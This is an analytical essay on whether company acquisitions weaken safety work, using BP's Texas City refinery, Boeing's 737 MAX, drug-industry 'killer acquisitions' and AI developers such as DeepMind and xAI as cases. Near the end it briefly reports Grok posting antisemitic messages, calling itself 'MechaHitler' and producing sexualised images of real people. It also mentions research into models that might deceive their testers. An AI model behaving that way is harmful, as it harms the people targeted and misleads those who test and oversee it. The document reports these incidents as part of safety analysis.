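BP took over the Texas City refinery in 1999. That year BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs to at least 25 per cent below their 1998 level by 2001, and the head of refining told managers to treat it as an order. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's fixed costs fell by 23.2 per cent within a year, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 per cent. Managers cut maintenance and inspection staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings. They also combined two control-room jobs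 into one, so a single operator was watching several units on the day of the explosion. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department for BP's sites in the area shrank from 28 people to 8.

Managers had some choice in how they responded to the target. The head of another BP refinery refused to make the full cut because they thought it was unsafe after years of earlier cuts.

BP also disbanded Amoco's central process safety group, which had written detailed standards and reported to a senior vice-president. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, rather than falls and other accidents that usually hurt one person. BP handed most of the group's work to the individual businesses and set up voluntary committees to share advice. This saved money, but process safety staff no longer reported to the top of the refining business. A buyer could do the same to an AI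 developer by breaking up its central safety team and leaving each product group to check its own models.

BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. Its spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named funding decisions as root causes, as EHS Today's *CSB* reported. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, could not determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects for cost reasons, but it had instructions not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion. A 2002 internal BP analysis is more telling because it linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

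BP could have afforded the repairs at its Texas City refinery. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, yet executives asked for a 25 per cent cut in its capital spending in 2005. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut reversed. Texas City shows that a rich parent company may choose not to pay for safety work, even though it can afford work that a small company could not.

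### How a low injury rate hid the danger

Before the explosion, Texas City's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average. BP's bonus scheme there weighted cost targets at 50 per cent and safety, measured only by the injury rate, at 10 per cent. But injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, and the number of leaks and other releases of material at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

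The share of process safety tasks that staff had closed fell from 95 to 79 per cent over the same period. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline had begun after BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of employees with several tasks would predict such a decline, although a growing list of faults could also have lowered the share.

Senior managers had ample warning of the danger at Texas City. On 15 March 2005, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives had considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

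The federal workplace safety agency relied on the same measure, sending its inspectors mainly to sites with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the explosion, it made no planned visits to any oil refinery for its most thorough type of process safety inspection. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it tracked how often its model refused harmful requests in ordinary chats and took a rising refusal rate as a reason to stop looking for rarer dangers.

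### What Amoco had already decided

Some of the decisions that led to the explosion predate the merger. The refinery's owners had several chances to replace the vent stack or connect it to a flare:

| Year | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Amoco | Set aside no separate money for replacing such stacks, because regulators seemed unlikely to require it |
| 1993 | Amoco | Rejected a $400 million project that would have replaced them all |
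| 1997 | Amoco | Replaced this stack with a similar one, although its own standard called for a safer system |
| 2002 | BP | Chose a smaller pipe for a new flare nearby, which saved $150,000 but left no room to connect this unit |

Amoco had also been cutting costs for years. BP's internal analysis found that the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52 per cent between 1992 and 1999. Assuming that BP calculated both percentages in the same way, costs fell from an index of 100 in 1992 to about 62.5 before BP's 23.2 per cent cut and 48 after it, so Amoco made nearly three-quarters of the total reduction. In 1994 Amoco also studied whether it could run the refinery with up to 31 per cent fewer staff.

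An independent Amoco might also have kept cutting costs and never replaced the stack, so these facts are weak evidence that the merger caused the explosion. The loss of the central safety group is better evidence, because BP disbanded it after the merger and Amoco might well have kept it. But that group had not stopped Amoco from installing the new stack in 1997.

BP's other American refineries provide a rough comparison. BP owned the Toledo refinery before the mergers. It acquired Texas City and Whiting with Amoco, and Carson and Cherry Point when it bought the oil company ARCO in 2000. The Baker panel visited all five in 2006 and found serious weaknesses in process safety culture at each. Some of these weaknesses seemed to predate BP's ownership. But staff and managers communicated openly at Cherry Point, and generally at Carson. BP had not established that kind of openness and trust at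 the other three, including Toledo.

This suggests that good habits can survive several years under a new owner, and that BP's problems did not come only from mergers. In 2000, BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, had three serious incidents, and BP engineers concluded that short-term cost targets had taken priority over safety there. Anyone assessing the Amoco merger at the time could have learned something from how BP ran its existing refineries. The buyer's record was also informative in hospital acquisitions, where buyers with poor patient ratings tended to lower the ratings of the hospitals they bought.

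BP could also have reviewed how the merger and budget cuts would affect safety before going ahead with them. American rules required a review before a refinery changed its equipment or procedures, but not before it changed its management or staffing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) asked regulators to require companies to review mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts too.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

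Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, but left the software out of the pilots' manual. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

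Many critics trace these decisions to 1997, when Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas. They argue that engineers had run Boeing until then and executives from McDonnell Douglas brought a stronger focus on costs and returns to shareholders. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main airliner factories, to Chicago. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. If the critics are right, the merger weakened the buyer, so acquiring an AI developer might also change how a large company runs its existing AI teams.

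The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives this argument some support. It discusses the merger under the heading "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures" and ends with a section called "The Once Great Engineering Firm". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. They attributed the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

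But the merger is part of the background in this account, not one of the investigation's five main themes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises these themes, which include production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

Later official findings suggest that the problems lasted. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the FAA at Congress's direction reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also found that employees who did certification work for the FAA could still face interference and retaliation. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the in-flight loss of a 737 MAX fuselage panel the year before on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its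 factory workers. These findings describe Boeing more than 25 years after the merger, so they cannot show whether its culture was better in 1996 or whether the merger changed it.

### Other explanations for the Boeing crashes

The first crash came 21 years after the merger. By then Boeing had changed chief executives several times, and many large American companies, including some that had never bought a rival, had come to focus more on shareholder returns. Boeing might have done the same without the merger.

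Rivalry with Airbus is a more direct explanation for the hurry. In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and the following year Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 dated from 1967, and a new version of an approved aircraft is quicker to certify than a new design. Airlines also wanted to avoid the expense of retraining pilots. Boeing would have faced the same competitor and customers even if engineers had led the company.

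Defenders of the merger argument can reply that competition from Airbus explains the pressure on Boeing but not why nobody stopped an unsafe design. The merger could have made that pressure more dangerous if engineers had lost the authority to delay a launch. Testing this would require evidence on how often Boeing's engineers won disputes over delays before and after the 1997 merger. Technical mistakes also complicate the argument. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the MAX's chief engineer had approved the software without fully understanding it, a mistake that giving him more authority would not have corrected.

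The FAA had also delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as proof that the rules were inadequate. Delegation may therefore have let the design pass regardless of how the merger had affected Boeing's culture. AI developers mostly test their own models, so they have a similar conflict of interest with or without a deal.

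On balance, the case that a merger weakened safety is stronger for BP than for Boeing. BP's records link an order given just after the merger to specific cuts in staff and training, and some of those cuts affected the work on the day of the explosion. The argument about Boeing relies on a gradual change in who had influence, which is harder to document.

### Choosing cases by outcome

Governments investigate disasters but rarely investigate mergers that go well. Suppose 1,000 companies in dangerous industries merge and five later have disasters, while five disasters also occur among 1,000 similar companies that did not merge. Investigators could accurately report that each of the five mergers led to budget cuts and that the cuts led to deaths. Mergers would still not have raised the overall risk, because other mergers may have prevented disasters. To estimate how often mergers lead to disasters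 like Texas City, researchers would need to know how many similar companies merged and made similar cuts without an accident.

Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was, because investigators search the files for messages that predicted the disaster. This is less of a concern at Texas City, where much of the evidence comes from audits, surveys and budgets that BP wrote before the explosion. Investigators chose which documents to emphasise, but knowledge of the disaster could not have influenced the contents.

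Accident inquiries can cover a much longer period than most statistical studies. Cohn and colleagues tracked workplaces for four years after a buyout, and Kannan and colleagues tracked hospitals for up to three. The Texas City refinery exploded six years after BP took it over, so a study that ended in 2002 would have missed the explosion and recorded lower costs and few injuries.

The delay was partly physical, because pipes and instruments can keep working for years without proper maintenance. Managers also moved on before the effects appeared. The refinery had five managers between 2001 and 2003. Consultants who surveyed its staff shortly before the explosion reported that managers found it more acceptable to save money on maintenance because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

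AI developers replace their models much faster than refineries replace their pipes, so a skipped test could cause harm within months. But if a new owner cut long-term safety research, the effects might take years to appear, and by then the executives who made the cut might have left.

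## What happens to research priorities after an acquisition

An AI developer's long-term safety research competes for staff and computing power with its other research, such as work on making models more capable or cheaper to run. A new owner has to decide which research to continue. Economists have tracked drug projects, patents and inventors through thousands of deals in other industries.

### Drugs that buyers stopped developing

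In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Another company later began developing a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the American market. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses this case to introduce the term "killer acquisition", in which an established company buys a possible competitor's project in order to end it.

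An invented example shows why this can pay. Suppose a start-up needs $60 million to finish a drug that would earn $100 million, $70 million of it from patients who now take an established company's drug. The start-up would gain $40 million by finishing it. If the established company owned the project, finishing it would bring in only $30 million of new earnings for $60 million of spending, so it would stop. If the start-up finished the drug alone, the established company would lose $70 million. Any purchase price between $40 million and $70 million therefore leaves both companies better off, although the drug never reaches patients.

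Cunningham and colleagues tested this idea on 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same biological way. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to show signs of continued development than acquired projects that did not overlap. The two groups had followed similar paths before the purchase. The difference was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs or its own patent had many years left, which is when it had most to lose from a new drug.

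Buyers do not seem to have simply dropped the weaker projects. The result also held for companies with only one drug, where the buyer had no better project to choose, and buyers did not pay significantly less for companies with overlapping projects. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered suspiciously just below the value at which American companies must notify competition regulators, while other purchases did not. Of the drugs bought just below that value, 1.8 per cent reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent of those bought just above it.

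To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, the researchers assumed that overlapping purchases come in two kinds. In a killer acquisition the project never continues, and in an ordinary purchase it continues at the same rate as other acquired projects, which was 17.5 per cent a year. The actual rate for overlapping projects was 13.4 per cent. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among them, then

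(1 − n) × 17.5 = 13.4,

which makes n about 23.4 per cent. Overlapping projects were 22.7 per cent of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 per cent of the total. Using the higher rate for projects that nobody acquired, 19.9 per cent, raises the estimate to 7.4 per cent. That is between 46 and 63 drug company purchases a year.

So even among overlapping purchases, most were probably not meant to end the project. The estimate also attributes the whole gap to that motive, although a buyer might instead close an overlapping project to avoid paying for the same work twice. Cunningham and colleagues do not conclude that society would be better off without these deals, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new drug projects.

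### Patents and research spending after mergers

A company can end one project and put the money into another, so its research as a whole also matters. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merged drug companies in Europe with similar companies unaffected by a merger. Patenting fell by more than 40 per cent at the merged companies within four years and by 25 per cent at their rivals, according to Haucap and Stiebale's later review. The fall at the merged companies came from technology fields where both parties had patented before the deal.

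Because of the fall at rivals, a researcher who used them as the comparison group would have estimated the effect of a merger at roughly 15 percentage points, less than half of the real figure. Comparisons among AI developers can go wrong in the same way, because a deal there can also affect other companies.

Haucap and Stiebale describe several other studies that found that research declined after mergers. In Ornaghi's study of large drug mergers, patenting fell by more than 25 per cent but research spending by only about 6 per cent. Szücs found that target companies cut research spending by 7 to 10 per cent a year after mergers that the European Commission had examined. Morzenti used a 2000 change in American law that exempted many smaller mergers from notification, and found that patenting fell by 30 per cent after mergers that were not reported to regulators.

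Ornaghi found, as Haucap and colleagues did, that patenting fell more when the two companies worked on similar technology, but also that it fell less when they sold similar products. Overlap in technology and overlap in products can therefore have opposite effects. The finding about products seems to contradict the theory of killer acquisitions, but both can be true, because a company may close one threatening drug project and still file as many patents as before.

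Bena and Li studied a broader range of industries and found that mergers increased innovation, and increased it more when the companies' technologies overlapped. Other positive results come from cross-border purchases, which can give a company access to new markets. Haucap and Stiebale think such samples include many deals between companies in different industries, where a loss of competition matters less. Zhang and Tong found that companies produced more patents after vertical mergers and shifted towards more complex inventions, although their industry-level data only roughly indicate which companies supply each other.

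Mergers can also change the kind of research that companies do. *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) found that drug mergers led to more innovation in labelling and manufacturing, but not to more approvals of new drugs. This suggests that owners favour improvements to products they already sell. However, research cited by Haucap and Stiebale found that competition between drug researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic pushed companies towards projects that were quick to finish but less promising. If competition between AI developers has the same effect, a merger that removed a competitor might allow more slow research, including safety research.

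### Buyouts, hard disks and corporate investors

Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg (2010), in *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment*, studied the patents of 472 companies bought by private equity funds and found no sign that the funds had cut long-term research. Such funds might seem the owners most likely to do so, because they take on heavy debts and sell companies early. The number of patents did not appear to fall. Patents applied for after the purchase received an average of 2.49 citations from other patents in their first three years, compared with 1.99 for earlier ones, an increase of 25 per cent. More citations usually mean that an invention has proved more important. The increase remained when the researchers compared each patent with others from the same year and field.

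The companies' research also became somewhat narrower. Citations rose most in fields where a company had concentrated before the purchase and in fields where it patented more afterwards. An owner that focuses on a company's strengths could help safety research at a developer that specialises in it, but hurt a small safety team at a developer known for something else.

Lerner and colleagues could not rule out that funds chose companies whose research was about to improve. They think this is unlikely to explain much, since most of the companies were in older industries where patents matter less and most of the increase came two or three years after the purchase. *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts*, however, argues that earlier research gives strong reason to suspect that purchases that take a company off the stock market reduce innovation, because companies need cash to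 pay interest. Evidence on debt in general is mixed. Lerner and colleagues cite a study that found more debt reduced research spending only at the smallest companies.

Mergers in 2011 and 2012 reduced the number of hard disk manufacturers from five to three. In *Mergers and innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) measured what happened to research spending, patents, new models and prices. The 2019 version of the paper reports that Seagate, which had bought Samsung's disk business, improved on all four measures. The results for Western Digital, which had bought Hitachi's, were mixed. The 2021 version attributes the differences between companies to how severe the regulators' conditions were. Western Digital, for instance, had to sell some of its new production lines to Toshiba.

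Every remaining manufacturer was a party to one of these deals, so none could serve as a comparison for what would have happened without the mergers. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) instead models the same industry over 20 years, as about a dozen companies became three. According to Haucap and Stiebale's summary, the incentive to innovate rose steeply as the first few competitors were added and then levelled off, and losing a competitor never increased it. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how companies make decisions, and the Seagate study's result depends on what would otherwise have happened to one company, so neither is strong enough to dismiss the other.

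Corporate venture capital is closer to the usual AI deal than any of these purchases. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compared start-ups that had corporate investors with start-ups backed only by independent venture funds. Those with corporate investors were younger, riskier and less profitable, but produced more and better patents. The paper suggests that corporate investors understood the technology better and were more willing to tolerate failure. Safety research often fails too, so a patient investor who understands it could be valuable. But corporate investors may also be good at spotting start-ups that are about to produce patents. They have an obvious use for inventions that fit their own products, and may be less patient with research that might delay those products.

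### Who stays after the purchase

A line of research can also end because the people who know how to do it leave. In *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), J. Daniel Kim used US Census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech start-ups after larger companies bought them. In the first year after the purchase, 34 per cent of these employees left, compared with 12 per cent of regular hires of similar age, sex and pay who joined the same buyers in the same year. The gap narrowed over the next two years.

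The 34 per cent figure excludes founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly 10 per cent of employees who never worked for the buyer for any length of time. Including that last group would raise the loss to about 41 per cent. Kim could not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but start-up employees who left were not much more likely to become unemployed than other leavers, which suggests that buyers did not dismiss most of them.

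Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their employer, while most of a start-up's staff have no say in who buys it. To test this, he classed a start-up and its buyer as mismatched if people who left the start-up had tended to join other young companies and people who left the buyer had tended to join older ones. Acquired employees were roughly 50 per cent more likely to leave in the first year if the companies were mismatched. A mismatch made no difference to ordinary recruits, who presumably knew what they were joining. High earners were also more likely to leave, probably because they had better offers, as safety researchers often do.

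A later version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), reports a smaller gap between acquired employees and ordinary recruits where the start-up's founders stayed, where the buyer kept it as a separate unit, and among employees who had been there longer. Separation may not be the cause, because buyers may leave alone the start-ups that are already doing well. Still, the result fits Shleifer and Summers' argument that staff rely on promises from particular managers. Companies that had bought several start-ups also got better at keeping people.

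Licence-and-hire deals might do better on this measure, because people can refuse the buyer's offer. But that choice is limited, since a researcher who refuses may be left at a start-up that has lost its leaders.

Researchers who stay after an acquisition do not necessarily continue the same work. Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of inventors at acquired drug companies went on to work for the buyer. Their average output fell by about 30 per cent, from 4.57 patents in the five years before the purchase to 3.16 in the five years after. The average for inventors who went elsewhere fell only from 4.36 to 4.09. The buyer may have kept people who had already done their best work, or given them tasks that produce fewer patents. They may also have worked less well in a large company.

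Some buyers may not care much what their new staff produce. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) presents a model in which two rivals buy start-ups mainly to deny each other talented people, even when the purchase would be unprofitable on its own. In another model, *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, a company buys the start-up that competes with it most closely for specialists so that it can pay them less. A buyer with either motive could be content to have a safety researcher work on something else. Both results are theoretical and don't show how often such purchases happen.

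### Duplicate safety teams

The drug studies give two reasons for cutting research that overlaps. The first is to protect sales of an existing product, and it rarely applies to safety research. A method for making one model safer does not take customers away from the buyer's other models, and the buyer can often use it on those models too. The estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of drug purchases are killer acquisitions therefore does not indicate how likely a buyer is to close an AI safety team.

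There are exceptions. If the target's researchers publish tests that expose faults in the buyer's models, continuing that work could reduce the buyer's sales. A buyer could also shut down the target's competing model, which might leave everyone who worked on it, including the safety team, without a purpose.

The second reason, saving money on duplicated work, applies directly. A buyer with its own safety team may decide that it doesn't need two groups testing whether models can help with cyberattacks. Merging them could be an improvement if the combined team gets more computing power and access to both companies' models. But two teams often try different methods, and Bennato and colleagues cite a model by Letina in which mergers reduce both duplication and the variety of projects. Suppose two teams each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem by independent methods. The chance that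 at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. If the buyer merges them and backs only one method, the combined team would need a 51 per cent chance of success to do as well.

Safety research that improves current products is probably more likely to survive an acquisition than research into dangers that future models might pose, such as whether a more capable model could deceive its testers. This inference is based on the drug companies that improved manufacturing but did not win more approvals, and on the narrowing of research after buyouts. It is weaker where the developer's leaders see future dangers as the main reason to do safety research.

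### Measuring research that nobody patents

Nearly all of these studies rely on patents, which are a poor measure of safety research. Safety researchers mostly produce papers, tests and software, and often give them away so that other developers can use them. A 40 per cent fall in drug patents therefore can't be used to estimate how much safety research an AI merger would end. Counting papers can also mislead, because a new owner may let researchers continue their work but stop them from publishing it. Other developers would lose access to that research, but the owner's own models would not necessarily become less safe.

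In the hard-disk industry, Bennato and colleagues found that research spending predicted new models and prices better than patents did. For AI, this is some reason to prefer figures on safety staff and computing power to publication counts. But a team of 50 could move from long-term research to checking products before launch without any change in those figures. To detect such a shift, an investigator would have to list the questions the team was working on before the deal and find out, two or three years later, whether anyone at the company still worked on them.

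The investigator should also find out where departing safety researchers went. Inventors who left acquired drug companies kept patenting almost as often as before, and *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) reports that many people who leave acquired start-ups start their own companies. Safety researchers who leave after a deal may continue their work at another developer, a university or a new organisation. The field would then keep most of their research, but the developer would lose the people who best knew its models' faults.

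## AI developers that were bought

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, so investigators have almost 13 years in which to look for changes in its safety practices. Most other purchases of AI developers or their staff date from 2024 or later, so slow effects may not have appeared yet.

### DeepMind's promised protections

DeepMind was a London research company whose founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), who resigned as a safety researcher there, writes that Google explicitly promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

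Google and DeepMind also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build, according to 9to5Google, citing an article in the magazine *1843*. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board.

This was an unusually strong control right, but the board could use it only once DeepMind had built AGI. As described, it would not have let anyone delay an ordinary product. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes a short published history of DeepMind's governance by Andreas Kirsch, who works there. By his account, the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and was then effectively defunct.

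DeepMind's leaders next sought legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

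Hassabis concluded that building trust with Google's leaders would achieve more than negotiating governance structures. He thought a board would probably fail when it was most needed. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and worse incentives, since he owns shares in the company and is friends with its managers. Turner adds that Hassabis adopted this view only after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused him a semi-independent board.

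The lapse of the ethics board shows that Google's promises were weak protection, but not that DeepMind would have been safer on its own. Without the sale, there would have been no ethics board, and DeepMind's founders would have shared control of any AGI with whoever else funded them.

### The merger with Google Brain

For nine years DeepMind kept its own management and stayed largely apart from Google Brain, Google's other AI research group. In April 2023 Google merged the two under Hassabis as Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Many of the hospital and workplace studies covered three or four years after a purchase. A study of DeepMind over the same period would have ended long before the 2023 merger, when DeepMind was still a well-funded research lab with few products to launch.

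The merger gave Hassabis more authority, because he now ran the development of Google's most important AI product. It also gave him launch dates to meet while he was responsible for DeepMind's safety research.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its vetting of research papers and could hold back those on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Google's ownership may not be the reason, since OpenAI, which had not been acquired, withheld most technical details of its GPT-4 model two years earlier.

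Competition could also explain the change in pace. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, relays Mallaby's view that the incentives for gradual release collapsed once consumers embraced ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. About five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

An independent DeepMind would have faced the same rivals with less money, but it would have had no search engine to defend and might have stayed out of the chatbot business. In the worked example of a parent company whose products needed the lab's next model, the parent lost more from each delay than the lab did. Google was in the parent's position in 2023, so its ownership may have made DeepMind more sensitive to competition that already existed.

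### DeepMind's safety reports

Safety reporting is the clearest improvement at DeepMind under Google. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm. The company published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

The revisions added substance. Google DeepMind (2025) described a fuller risk assessment in the third version, including explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version added a set of capability levels for the company to track and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, judges it better overall but finds the new governance section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited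 outside accountability.

Google's practice fell behind the framework in the spring of 2025. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and test results. It had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish this kind of information. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that there was still no model card a week later. Google published one later that month. The testing may have been sound, but people outside the company had no way to check it for several weeks.

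Google DeepMind's reporting then recovered. For Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, the company published a separate report on the tests its framework requires. The report covers, for example, how the model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and describes its estimates of the possible harm as highly uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in the same month as the model.

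Google's ownership only partly explains why DeepMind adopted such a framework. DeepMind was the third leading developer to do so, after Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had been acquired. An independent DeepMind would probably have felt the same pressure to follow them, though it might have had less money for the tests.

The power to delay a release at Google DeepMind has become more formal. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published rules, notes that before Google DeepMind deploys a model widely, an internal body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), a forum within Google DeepMind approves releases, and a council of Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors also reviews them. Everyone with the power to delay a release therefore either works for Google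 or sits on the board of its parent, Alphabet, although DeepMind's founders had wanted others to hold some of that power.

### The Pentagon contract

By contrast, Google loosened its limits on military use. In 2018, under pressure from its staff, Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion defence contract. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-signed a post that removed these exclusions. Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework on the same day, so anyone who scored only the framework would have recorded an improvement and missed the removal of the exclusions.

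Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A separate Fortune (2026) article quotes a post by Turner saying that Google could not veto particular uses and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. The filters matter most for safety practices because they are among the safeguards Google tests and reports on.

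Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on use and a review body. Any of the body's advice that was overruled would be listed in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy employees, but Turner never received an assessment from them. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal anyway, and DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign to form a union.

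Turner criticised the plan in a large internal discussion channel and wrote directly to his chief executive, and his account does not suggest that Google punished him for it. On this evidence, Google protected staff who objected but gave them no way to stop the deal. Turner acknowledges, however, that an ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, so some power to refuse work remained elsewhere.

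Turner resigned over the deal and criticizes it, but his account is not the only evidence for the main events. It is much less certain that Google's ownership caused them. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same threat and might well have accepted the terms.

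The best argument that ownership mattered is that DeepMind's founders cared enough about military use to raise it when they sold the company. But Hassabis himself later defended the new policy, saying Google needed to work with governments to ensure that democratic values prevailed. He may have changed his mind as AI became more important to national defence, or after 12 years as a Google executive. Nobody can tell which from his public statements.

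### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. It has since been through two mergers with his other companies, and the order of events matters a great deal:

| Date | Change of ownership | Safety event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X | |
| July 2025 | | xAI's chatbot, Grok, posts antisemitic messages and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
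| September 2025 | | xAI dismisses the engineer Devin Kim |
| January 2026 | | Regulators investigate sexualised images of real people made with Grok |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | |
| June 2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public | Kim sues xAI and SpaceX |
| November 2026 | | SpaceX lays off most of the team behind Grok's image and video tool |

Grok's best-known failures came before SpaceX bought xAI, so that purchase could not have caused them. They came after xAI merged with X, and the merger may have contributed. xAI blamed the July episode on a code change that made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. But Grok was already replying to people on X before then, and Musk controlled both companies, so the same fault could have occurred without the merger.

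Kim's lawsuit is about how xAI treated people who raised such problems. He joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI neglected safety, and warned that this made unlawful acts virtually certain, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposed safeguards and fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim also says he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the Hitler episode, according to Sizov's *xAI Fired an Engineer Who Raised the Alarm over Grok's Safety* (2026).

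These are allegations. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and is asking for unspecified damages.

Even if everything in the lawsuit is true, it is not evidence that SpaceX weakened safety at xAI, because Ba dismissed Kim about five months before the takeover. SpaceX is presumably a defendant because it now owns xAI. Judging only by the timing, the merger with X could have been a cause, but Kim blames Ba, who had been at xAI since it was founded. Kim also says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. That would resemble the delegation experiments by Hamman and colleagues, in which people could benefit from selfish decisions without making them. It would be a failing of xAI's own management that can be explained without any deal.

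xAI had serious safety failures before SpaceX bought it, so anyone comparing it with other developers in late 2026 could wrongly blame SpaceX for them. To show that the acquisition weakened safety practices, an investigator would need evidence that xAI tested less, published less or employed fewer safety staff after February 2026 than it would have without the acquisition.

The November layoffs are weak evidence about whether acquisitions weaken safety practices. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine lost their jobs in the group that SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence. They were a product team, not a safety team. Some of them may have maintained the tool's filters, in which case the layoffs could make it more dangerous. The tool could also do less harm if the layoffs lead SpaceX to offer it to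 fewer people.

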